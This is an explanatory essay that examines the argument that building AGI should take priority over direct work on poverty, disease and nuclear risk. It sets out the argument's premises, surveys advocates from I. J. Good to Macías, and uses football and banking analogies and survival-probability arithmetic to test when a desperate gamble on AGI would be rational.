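# Should building AGI come before today's social problems? The "Hail Mary" case and the objections to it

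## What the argument claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of its supporters argue that this should come before direct work on disease, poverty, climate change and war, because AGI would solve those problems faster than people can. Opponents call this a gamble with other people's lives, and many add that a shortage of intelligence is not what keeps people poor or sick.

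The "Hail Mary" case is a family of arguments that AGI is the best available route to solving the world's hard problems, so developing it should take priority over working on them directly. The name comes from American football, where a Hail Mary is a very long forward pass, usually thrown by a losing team in the last seconds of a half, with little chance that anyone will catch it. The label fits some of the arguments better than others, since a person can want AGI first without thinking that the world's situation is desperate or that AGI is a long shot. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) uses the term for an unrelated proposal to give an AI the goal of following the lead of other hypothetical AIs elsewhere in the multiverse, as a fallback in case nobody works out how to give it human values.

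### Comparing problems

In this debate, present problems are current harms that people already know how to reduce, such as malaria, hunger, poverty and carbon emissions. Alzheimer's disease is different because nobody yet knows how to cure it. An argument for waiting for AGI can therefore sound strong when the example is Alzheimer's and weak when it is malaria, which bed nets can prevent.

Cause prioritisation is the practice of comparing problems to decide where extra money or work would do the most good, usually by looking at how large the problems are, how easy it is to make progress on them and how many people already work on them. The good that the next dollar or hour does is its marginal value, which can differ from the average. Suppose a malaria programme spends its first $10 million on the worst-hit villages and saves 2,000 lives, then spends a second $10 million on villages with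 fewer mosquitoes and saves 1,000. The programme has saved an average of 150 lives per million dollars, but the second $10 million saved only 100 per million, and a new donor should expect that rate or a little less.

If the donor gives the next million to AI research and malaria nets were the best alternative, the 100 lives are the gift's opportunity cost, meaning the good the money would have done in its best other use. Total and marginal value are easy to confuse when the subject is AGI. A machine that cured every disease would have enormous total value, but one more dollar spent on hastening it could still be worth almost nothing if the machine would arrive on the same day without that dollar.

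### What counts as AGI

Researchers disagree on how to define AGI, and the choice of definition can change whether a given system counts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against the main families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological testing, efficiency at learning new skills, or a ladder of capability levels did not, and economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so another reader might classify some cases differently. But the definitions measure different things, and more test results alone will not make them agree.

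The most detailed psychological definition comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI with the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and they score systems on ten abilities, each worth 10 percent, using tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Both models, which are now old, got zero for storing new long-term memories. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also compares systems with people across ten faculties, and distinguishes systems that beat the median person on all ten from those that reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

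That last gap is a large one for the Hail Mary case. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialist know-how and physical skill, so a machine could score 100 percent on their tests and still be unable to develop a new vaccine. The hope must rest on something more, either many copies working quickly or superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who observes that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas himself thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general though not very good. If he is right, AGI has existed for years without ending malaria or extreme poverty, so advocates of the Hail Mary case must mean something stronger.

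At the end of 2026, the best AI systems are far ahead of most people at some intellectual work but fall short of a competent employee at other work. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The same month, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra was then used to formalise and verify it. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. AI systems have done less well at office work. The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks its own staff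 do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best average score was 65 percent, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the newest, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

In September, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same. AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

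### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has six premises and a conclusion. Different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. *The problems are grave.* Death counts, poverty surveys and emissions records bear on this, and hardly anyone in the debate disputes it. About 150,000 people die every day. Close to five million children a year die before the age of five.

2. *Direct work on them is slow or failing.* The evidence is trials of health and anti-poverty programmes, together with long-run trends in deaths, incomes and emissions. "Slow" only means something against a baseline, which in this debate is what would happen to the world if AGI came later or never came. A programme that moves slowly because it has little money is also a different case from one that does not work.

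3. *AGI would solve them.* Here the evidence comes from the economics of bottlenecks (a bottleneck is the slowest necessary step in solving a problem, which limits the gain from speeding up the others) and from what AI has already done for health, science and poor people. The disagreement is mostly about whether intelligence is the missing ingredient. A farmer who cannot afford fertiliser gains little from a better theory of soil.

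4. *AGI can arrive soon enough.* Forecasts and test scores bear on this, and the forecasts are shaky. Expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites put the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 2047, yet put even odds of full automation of labour at 2116, although the two questions sound nearly alike. Those answers also predate the advances of 2026. And how soon is soon enough varies with the problem: a patient with late-stage cancer may have months.

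5. *Its dangers are acceptable.* Part of this is a factual matter: how likely AGI is to cause a disaster, up to and including existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Safety tests on current systems and expert judgement both help a little. How much risk a few people may impose on everybody else is a matter for moral philosophy and decision theory, and no test score will answer it.

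6. *Extra effort now would bring AGI sooner or make it go better.* This is a claim about marginal value, so the evidence is models of timing and estimates of cost-effectiveness. Musser writes that the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment. A donor who adds ten thousand dollars to that will not move the date by any amount that anyone could measure. The same sum might count for more in safety research, if fewer people are funding it.

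7. *So AGI should come first.*

Some of these premises are in tension. A machine able to end cancer, war and poverty within a few years would have to be extremely powerful, which makes its dangers hard to dismiss. Evidence that AGI would solve these problems can therefore weaken the case that its risks are tolerable. Similarly, if AGI is certain to arrive in three years whatever anyone does, it may well come soon enough, but a campaign to hasten it could achieve almost nothing.

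The six premises are also less likely to all be true than any one of them is. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the full set about a 26 percent chance (0.8 to the sixth power). This figure is rough because the premises are not fully independent. An advocate can answer that so large a prize is worth pursuing at much worse odds, but that is true of only some desperate bets.

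### Three conclusions that people run together

"AGI should come first" could mean at least three things:

- People should build AGI sooner.
- Making AGI safe deserves more resources than present problems.
- Neglecting present problems is therefore acceptable.

A person can hold any one of these without the other two. Suppose three trustees are dividing up a foundation's budget. Mara, whose father has Alzheimer's, wants AGI as soon as possible. She thinks the companies are handling safety well enough, and she votes to double the malaria grant. Tomas votes to move the next million dollars from malaria to AI safety because he thinks a badly made AGI could kill everyone. He wants development to slow down, and he would be appalled if governments took his vote as a reason to cut their own malaria budgets. Ines doesn't want to speed up AGI or fund safety research. She expects AGI by 2030 regardless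 and thinks it will soon deal with malaria, so she votes to end the malaria grant and save the money.

The three trustees rely on different premises. Mara has to believe that the dangers are acceptable and that a push would change when AGI arrives. Issawiki's *AI will solve everything argument against AI safety*, a short entry in a personal wiki, describes a blunter version of her view and criticizes it as making little sense. In this version, the world's other problems are so pressing that people should race to AGI and gamble that it will turn out well by default.

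Tomas doesn't need the premise that the dangers are acceptable. If safety research can reduce the dangers, his case is stronger the less acceptable they are. He may still share Mara's hopes for what AGI could do. Issawiki quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives such hopes as a reason for working on AI safety ahead of biological risks. He argues that people who fixed the risk from AI would probably have powerful AI to help with the biology, while fixing all biological risk would leave the risk from AI. Tallinn also considers the gambler's version, in which the expected benefits justify a risk of killing everyone. He doesn't believe it, but he wouldn't put its chance of being true at zero.

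The hardest step for Ines is getting from the premises to her vote. Even if AGI arrives in exactly five years and immediately ends child deaths, about 25 million children under five will die before then at the present rate, and nets, vaccines and other known means would save some of them. A child who survives until AGI arrives would also share in its benefits, so belief in AGI makes saving that child worth more. A confident forecast does weaken the case for work that brings benefits only in the long run, such as a drug programme that needs twenty years to produce a drug. But to justify not buying nets this season, Ines would also have to name a better use for the money or argue that deaths in the meantime do not count for much.

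## How advocates have put the case

Ines is a fictional example, and few people who have publicly argued for AGI would vote with her. Since the late 1950s, advocates have given several different reasons for putting AGI first. Some wanted AGI sooner, some wanted more work on making it safe, and at least two changed their minds.

### One invention to solve everything

I. J. Good was a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, which would set off an "explosion". After that, they could hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opened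 with one of the strongest statements of the Hail Mary case: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." By "ultraintelligent machine" he meant what people now call superintelligence.

Writers often quote Good's further claim that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that they usually drop Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd, because people who did not already control the machine would have little reason to trust its advice about how to control it. In 1998 Good wrote in a biographical note that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He still believed the machine would be enormously powerful, but he had come to think that international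 competition would keep people from stopping a takeover by machines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, made a similar turn much earlier in life. At 17 he published an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity". The Singularity is the creation of intelligence greater than any human's. In *Sites*, a mailing-list post announcing the essay, Yudkowsky (1996) offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

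In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructed his earlier argument for building a superintelligence. He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility (a number for how good it is) of zero, so that possibility cannot affect which action is best. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find it in 2,500 years, so the problem was probably too hard for humans, and somebody should build a superintelligence to solve it. The older Yudkowsky found more mistakes in this argument than he could count. One was his unnoticed assumption that any mind clever enough to work out what is right would feel bound to do it.

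Yudkowsky (1999) also gave a more practical reason to hurry in *The Plan to Singularity*. He argued that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, so a self-improving AI had to arrive first. He set a target of 2010 and would have preferred 2005. Both dates passed without a superintelligence or a nanotechnological war, so the deadline meant to justify the rush was wrong.

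*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already treats it as a separate question whether such a mind would do the world any good. Yudkowsky's full reversal came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and seeing that the risk he had been willing to take would have killed him. He had made careful arguments for going at full speed, and he used to say that if he slowed down, rivals who ignored safety would win. His new rule was not to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe. He did not deny that lives were at stake in the meantime, but he thought this did not make an unsafe design safe. The rule is very demanding and does not account for the harm that waiting could cause.

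DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010 and now part of Google, turned the idea that one invention could solve everything into a company motto. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. This is only the premise that AGI would solve the problems, without any support or a date.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses the same premise to argue for safety research. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) reviews the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, including that climate change, pandemics and social injustice matter more. He answers that safe superintelligence is "a possible meta-solution" to all the other existential threats, so money spent on AI risk indirectly helps with those too. He adds that AGI will probably arrive before the severe effects of climate change.

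This is a better answer for pandemics than for social injustice, which does not threaten human existence. It also depends on safety research having a fair chance of success. Yampolskiy himself is pessimistic about that, and writes in the same paper that the best people can hope for is some non-zero probability of safe behaviour. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares the task to writing the most complex software ever on the first try, with no bugs then or for a hundred years afterwards. If the odds are that poor, the expected help with pandemics is small, and the main reason left to fund safety research is to avoid a disaster from AI.

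### Every day of delay costs lives

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. One objector wrote on Twitter that people with terminal illnesses did not have that long to wait. The journalist Kelsey Piper thought the objection deserved a thorough discussion, which she gave it in an essay on the downsides of caution.

Piper's argument is about the number of researchers. There are tens of thousands of top biomedical scientists, and every field has useful problems that nobody has time to work on. If AI could do everything these scientists do, companies could run hundreds of millions of copies, which would multiply the present effort more than a thousandfold. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years. Piper assumes that more researchers would bring cures roughly in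 proportion, which is doubtful where a drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse.

Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She gave one of the more careful accounts of the harms of delay, but she still wanted companies to slow down because the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery seemed too high to her.

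A year's delay would lose at most about 55 million lives (150,000 a day for 365 days), and that assumes AGI would end all death on the day it arrived. The real figure would be lower, since AGI could not prevent every death and even a perfect cure takes time to test, manufacture and deliver. Whether the delay is worth the loss depends on how much risk the extra year removes. Nick Bostrom modelled this trade-off in a 2026 paper.

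In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths which a blocked AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He also described a long campaign to demoralise society, whose names he said include "existential risk" and the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets on poverty, hunger and health. Andreessen does consider poverty important, and he expects markets and technology to end it.

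Andreessen's use of the word "murder" commits him to more than he may want. If keeping a life-saving technology from people is murder, then a government that blocks a shipment of bed nets is also a murderer, and the evidence against it is firmer because the nets exist and work. Andreessen also leaves out anyone whom a hastily built AI might kill. His argument depends on the dangers being acceptable, which the manifesto asserts with more confidence than evidence.

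### Intelligence is scarce and getting cheaper

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argues in *The World Needs More Intelligence* that human intelligence is expensive and AI is cheap, so people who want to solve a problem as big as climate change should invest more in AI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has similarly bet on AI to address climate change. Ng's argument requires only cheap, useful AI, not AGI, which makes it easier to defend than the Hail Mary case but also a different claim.

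Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the larger version of the case in "The Gentle Singularity" (2025). He wrote that ideas and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that people with plenty of both could in theory have anything else. He mentioned good governance as a further condition only in brackets, although much of the dispute about whether AGI could end war or poverty is about governance. Altman wants researchers to solve alignment first, which means making sure that AI systems reliably pursue what people want. He then wants companies to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

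The evidence supports the advocates on price. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Some costs have fallen faster. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than eighteen months later, 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

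But this is the price of a fixed level of performance on test questions. It doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive, and Epoch's trials of AI on its own staff's work show that AI can score well on tests and still fall far short of a usable result. A low price also doesn't prove that intelligence was the scarce resource.

The falling price of AI reasoning also weakens the case for hurrying some kinds of spending. If the trend holds, a foundation that waits a year can buy about thirteen times as much with the same money. That might justify delaying a computing-heavy research project, but not a purchase of bed nets, whose price is not falling at that rate.

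### Civilisation is failing without it

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, starts from a much gloomier baseline. In a 2023 interview for The Inside View, *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, he compares people to locusts in swarming mode. Farming societies held a few hundred million people for ages, industrial society very quickly raised the number into the billions, and Bach doesn't see how that can last. "Per default, we are dead," he says, by which he means the end of a peaceful and well-fed technological civilisation, not necessarily extinction.

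He thinks AGI might help because the world now changes faster than leaders can predict, so they have stopped making long-term plans. With a good enough AI, anyone about to buy a product or start a business could look up the consequences for the whole species. This assumes that people who knew the consequences would act on them, but governments have had decent forecasts of global warming for decades.

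When the interviewer asked how likely it was that half of humanity would die within fifty years from causes other than AI, Bach said he could not put any numbers on it. Without a number or a date, his view gives little guidance about speed, because a collapse in thirty years would be a reason to hurry and one in three thousand would leave plenty of time to be careful. Bach also said that fifty-year predictions in science fiction are usually terrible because too many factors interact. The same difficulty applies to predictions of collapse. Bach does not call for haste himself, and he answered "Neither" when the interviewer asked whether he feared a race to AGI or thought that faster was better.

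Good's sentence about survival and Yudkowsky's argument about a race against nanotechnology have the same form. Arturo Macías has made a more recent version based on the danger of nuclear war. These arguments best fit the name "Hail Mary."

### A call for public money

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, thinks AGI is late because nobody tried hard enough. Chace reports in *Never work with children … or animals … or humans* that Goertzel argued in a talk nearly twenty years earlier that a serious effort could reach the Singularity in a decade. Goertzel points to the American response to the 2008 financial crisis, which Chace puts at $4 trillion, and thinks governments should spend on that scale on either AGI or longevity research, which is direct work on disease.

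Goertzel expects that a benign superintelligence could bring about nearly any outcome people want. He thinks the hard part is the transition, and he wants open-source projects under democratic control to run it, not a company or a single government. He strongly rejects Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction and thinks a superintelligence would most likely be indifferent to people. But an indifferent superintelligence could still harm people, as builders do to ants when they pave over their nests.

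His main premise is that extra money would bring AGI sooner. This was more plausible when AGI research had little funding. Companies have since invested enormous sums without the public programme he wanted, so another billion would make less difference now than it would have then.

### What each of them asks for

The table covers only the statements described above.

| Advocate | Premise that carries most weight | Asks for | Present problems |
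|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | People will not survive without AGI | Speed, if the machine is controllable | Makes no claim |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 to 2000 | Nanotechnology will destroy people first | Speed | Current work still matters |
| Yudkowsky, from late 2002 | The dangers are not acceptable | Safety first | Makes no claim |
| Hassabis | AGI would solve everything else | AGI first, at no stated pace | Makes no claim |
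| Yampolskiy | Safe AGI would remove other existential threats | Safety work | Safety work helps indirectly |
| Piper | AGI would greatly speed up medicine | A slower pace | Grave and urgent |
| Andreessen | AGI would save lives at little risk | Speed | For markets and technology to solve |
| Ng | Intelligence is the scarce ingredient | More investment in AI | Apply AI to them |
| Altman | Intelligence and energy are the limits | Safety, then wide access | Makes no claim |
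| Bach | Civilisation fails by default | Neither speed nor delay | Makes no claim |
| Goertzel | Money would bring AGI sooner | Speed, under open control | Would fund longevity too |

None of these advocates says outright that people may neglect present problems. The entry for the young Yudkowsky comes from a dispute about whether the idea of the Singularity encourages such neglect. The researcher Anders Sandberg warned on a mailing list that the idea could lead to cultishness and passivity. Yudkowsky replied that the Singularity "validated, not invalidated, our current efforts", because people could stop worrying about the far future and concentrate on the near term. Then a professor he knew read "Staring into the Singularity", liked it, and started talking about retiring. Yudkowsky reported this in a post titled *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (1997). One professor is not much evidence, but the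 reaction suggests that readers can draw a conclusion the writer rejects.

### Who gains from the argument

Several of these advocates make money from AI. Altman and Hassabis run two of the largest AI laboratories, Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, Goertzel heads the AI company SingularityNET, and Ng has an AI education business and a fund that starts AI companies. Yampolskiy compares developers who dismiss the risks to the tobacco companies that told the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He thinks any ethics panel would flag the conflict of interest.

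A speaker's financial stake should make listeners careful, but it does not make the argument wrong. The stake matters when listeners cannot check a claim themselves. Anyone can compare what Ng and Altman say about price with Epoch's figures, and their claims hold up well. Nobody can yet test whether superintelligence would be safe or would cure most diseases, so listeners have to rely on the speaker's judgement, and a large financial stake is a good reason to trust that judgement less.

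Some groups have an interest in raising alarm about AI. Safety researchers raise money by describing dangers, and Ng complains that large businesses told the media and governments that AI is scary and impossible to control. Piper argued for caution even though she had a strong personal reason to want speed, which is good evidence that she meant it, though she could still be mistaken.

### What laboratory leaders said in 2026

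In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The heads of several leading laboratories then called for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, did so in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026).

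In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause and still believes in the benefits of AI, which he described at length in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". If AGI ended all death on arrival, and one such wait delayed it by the full 60 to 90 days, between 9 and 13.5 million more people would die. The true number would be far smaller, and Amodei evidently thinks the added safety justifies the wait.

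David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He may be right about the motive, but the motive doesn't determine whether waiting would make the next model safer.

The laboratories have kept building in the meantime. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can sincerely want a slower race and still refuse to slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. In 1998, Good thought that this kind of competition, between countries, would make people unable to stop.

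## When a desperate bet is rational

Good in 1965, and later the young Yudkowsky, reasoned that humanity was heading for destruction, so even a risky attempt at AGI was better than none. Such bets are sometimes sensible, and football teams make them every season when they throw Hail Mary passes.

### Why a losing team throws long

In a 2024 game, Washington was losing to Chicago with two seconds left and 52 yards to go. The team had a 1.4 percent chance of winning at that point, according to the Washington Commanders' *Breaking down every moment before, during and after Washington's Hail Mary TD*. The quarterback threw the ball as far as he could, and Washington won. Teams scored on 16 of 193 such passes between 2009 and 2019, or about 8 percent, according to ESPN figures cited by WUSA9.

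*Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) uses invented odds for three plays to show when a Hail Mary makes sense. A run gains 3 yards 90 percent of the time, for an average of 2.7 yards. A short pass gains 10 yards 25 percent of the time, for an average of 2.5 yards. A Hail Mary gains 50 yards 2 percent of the time, for an average of 1 yard. The Hail Mary has the lowest average, but it is the only one of the three that can win the game for a team that needs 50 yards and has one play left.

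The same reasoning applies to a whole game, where a plan with a worse expected margin can give a team a better chance of winning. That chance depends on the team's expected lead divided by the standard deviation of the final margin, which measures how widely the result could vary. A team that expects to lose by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5, has about a 2 percent chance of winning. If it switches to a riskier plan and expects to lose by 12, with a standard deviation of 10, its chance rises to about 12 percent.

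Three conditions make this work:

- *Only reaching a threshold counts.* A team that gains 49 of the 50 yards it needs has still lost.
- *Time is running out.* Skinner shows that a team with very many plays left should simply maximise its average score. With ten plays left, his rule of thumb favours running if the team needs fewer than 28 yards, and the long pass only if it needs more than 49.
- *Losing by more costs nothing.* If an opponent catches the ball on the last play, the team is no worse off than if the ball had hit the ground.

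### Gambling with other people's losses

Economists and political scientists call it "gambling for resurrection" when someone takes a bad risk because they are about to lose anyway and others will bear any further loss. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has only $95 million. If it closes now, the owners get nothing and the deposit insurer pays $5 million. But the owners could instead take a bet with a 20 percent chance of gaining $20 million and an 80 percent chance of losing $20 million. If they win, they keep $15 million after paying the depositors, and if they lose, the insurer pays $25 million. The bet is worth $3 million to the owners on average, but it raises the insurer's expected bill from $5 million to $20 million.

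Something like this may have happened at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Book Value Risk Management of Banks*, found that the bank had protected about 12 percent of its securities against rising interest rates at the end of 2021, but only 0.4 percent a year later, after rates had climbed. They suspect that some weak banks sold their protection to bet that rates would fall, though they call this explanation speculative.

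Leaders who are losing a war face a similar temptation. Downs and Rocke (1994) use a formal model in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* to show why a leader might continue a failing war that well-informed citizens would end. Citizens often cannot tell a bad decision from bad luck, so they judge leaders by results, and a leader who stops while losing can expect to be removed from office. In *Led Astray*, Prorok (2018) argues that leaders responsible for a civil war have the same reason to prolong it.

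In these cases a bigger loss leaves the gambler no worse off but does great harm to other people. An AI company about to fall behind its rivals is in a similar position if it can save itself by releasing a model too early, because most of the people a bad release could hurt don't work there. The comparison is weaker for the worst outcome, because an AI that killed everyone would kill its developers too.

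A desperate bet is easier to justify when the person making it bears the risk, as when a dying patient tries an unproven drug. If the drug also had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone else in the hospital, the patient's desperation would not be enough to justify taking it.

### Testing the conditions on the world's problems

Most of the world's problems have no threshold that a solution must reach before it does any good. If a programme cuts malaria deaths in a district from 2,000 a year to 1,000, it saves 1,000 people a year, even if its target was zero deaths. Where partial success counts, options should be compared by their average results, and a long shot with a poor average is a bad choice. AGI might still have the better average once its dangers are taken into account, but its advocates have to show that it does, and they can't show it by pointing to the desperate state of the world.

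Time is running out for many individuals, such as people with late-stage cancer. This is harder to say of humanity as a whole, unless ageing is the deadline, as it is in some models of when to build AGI. Child deaths have more than halved since 1990, so people working to prevent them are making progress and have many more chances to reduce them further.

A Hail Mary makes sense for a losing football team partly because losing by more points hardly matters. Human extinction, however, would be far worse than the present, even with its malaria and poverty, because it would kill eight billion people, most of whom want to go on living, and prevent any future generations.

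### Macías and his critics

The conditions for a desperate bet fit AGI better if we expect catastrophe without it. Survival does have a threshold, and a danger that builds up over the years works rather like a deadline. Arturo Macías (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, argued on these grounds that the danger of nuclear war justifies rushing to AGI. In his view, financial, ecological and political crises are survivable in themselves, but each makes war more likely, and a war can turn nuclear.

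He saw two ways out. One was for trade, education and open government to make conquest less attractive. This had seemed to him to work from the end of the Cold War until the mid-2010s, when Russia and China turned back towards one-man rule. The other was technology. He thought a superhuman AI could predict the effects of policies better than any government and would have no national interest of its own, so countries that followed its advice would gain a decisive advantage. He concluded that "we shall recklessly gamble for resurrection", recommending what economists describe as a failure of incentives.

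Macías assumes that a superhuman AI would be impartial because it is not human. Its goals would depend on how its developers trained it, and a government that controlled it could use it against other countries.

Replying to Macías's post, Jackson Wagner accepted that nuclear war could be among the most likely causes of death for someone Macías's age. A 45-year-old has about a 0.5 percent chance of dying in a given year, so a 0.2 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war, which Wagner found believable, could be the largest single risk. But he thought the same might soon be true of AI. A nuclear risk of 0.5 percent a year adds up to roughly 15 percent over thirty years, and he was not convinced that the risk of an AI catastrophe over that period was any smaller.

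Wagner also pointed out that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, while a hostile superintelligence might leave none. Another commenter, TGGP, agreed that nuclear war was not an existential risk.

Macías replied that the survivors would live under military dictatorships, one of which would eventually build AGI for its own ends. He argued that if recovery took 1,000 years and a major nuclear war came every 150, people would never escape, so it was better for today's democracies to build AGI first. His scenario is possible, but he gave no evidence for either number. Germany and Japan became stable democracies after the destruction of 1945, though they had outside help that might not exist after a large nuclear war.

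Wagner said he would accept an extra decade of nuclear risk in exchange for a pause in which researchers worked on alignment. At 0.5 percent a year, the chance of nuclear war over that decade would be about 5 percent. If nuclear war and an AI catastrophe are equally bad, the trade is worth making when the research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. If the AI catastrophe is worse, a smaller reduction is enough.

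### When the gamble improves the odds

Macías and Wagner compare two kinds of danger. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, following Bostrom, defines a state risk as one that grows the longer people are exposed to it, such as the risk of nuclear war. A step risk comes from making a change, such as building AGI, and does not generally grow if the change takes longer.

Suppose the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war is 1 percent a year. The chance of surviving 50 years is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. Now suppose that building AGI carries a one-off 10 percent risk of catastrophe but, if it goes well, cuts the nuclear risk to 0.1 percent a year. The chance of surviving 50 years becomes 0.9 × 0.999⁵⁰, or about 86 percent, so on these numbers the 10 percent risk is well worth taking.

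But if the nuclear risk is already only 0.1 percent a year, people have a 95 percent chance of getting through 50 years without the gamble. Taking it would lower their chance to 90 percent even if AGI then removed all nuclear risk. The gamble that cuts the risk to 0.1 percent a year breaks even when the starting risk is about 0.31 percent a year.

Estimates of the real risk fall on both sides of that line. The physicist David Gross puts the chance of nuclear war at 2 percent a year, according to NDTV. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists took 10 percent a year as an upper bound, because nuclear deterrence had lasted about sixty years without a nuclear attack. It ruled out 0.1 percent as too low, because that would imply that civilisation could expect to survive about ten crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis.

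The largest expert survey gives lower numbers. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster said 1 percent, or about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year over 21 years.

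| Yearly risk | Whose figure | Chance of avoiding it for 50 years, without the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Gross | 36% |
| 1% | The worked example | 61% |
| 0.5% | Wagner's higher figure | 78% |
| 0.24% | Experts in Williams and colleagues | 89% |
| 0.05% | Superforecasters in Williams and colleagues | 98% |

With the gamble, the figure is 86 percent, or 90 percent if AGI removes all later nuclear risk. So the gamble looks excellent on Gross's estimate, fairly good on Wagner's, close to even on the experts' and bad on the superforecasters'. None of these estimates is firm, because two countries have never fought each other with nuclear weapons. The survey may also be out of date, because the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) describes three military operations in 2025 that took place under the threat of nuclear weapons.

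The example also favors the gamble by treating both disasters as equally bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports on a 2022 tournament in which participants forecast nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction separately. The nuclear experts gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, but only a 0.55 percent chance that they would cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Superforecasters gave 4 percent and 0.074 percent. *Nuclear weapons problem profile* puts the chance of a nuclear war within a century at 20 to 50 percent and the existential risk from it at around 0.01 percent. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction would therefore accept a 10 percent risk from AGI to remove a nuclear risk of well under 1 percent.

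AGI might not reduce the yearly nuclear risk, and the race to build it could raise that risk. Goldstein and Salib, in Lawfare, ask whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence, which works because a country that attacks first can expect to be destroyed in return. If China believed that an American AGI would soon be able to find and disable its missiles, it would have a reason to strike before then.

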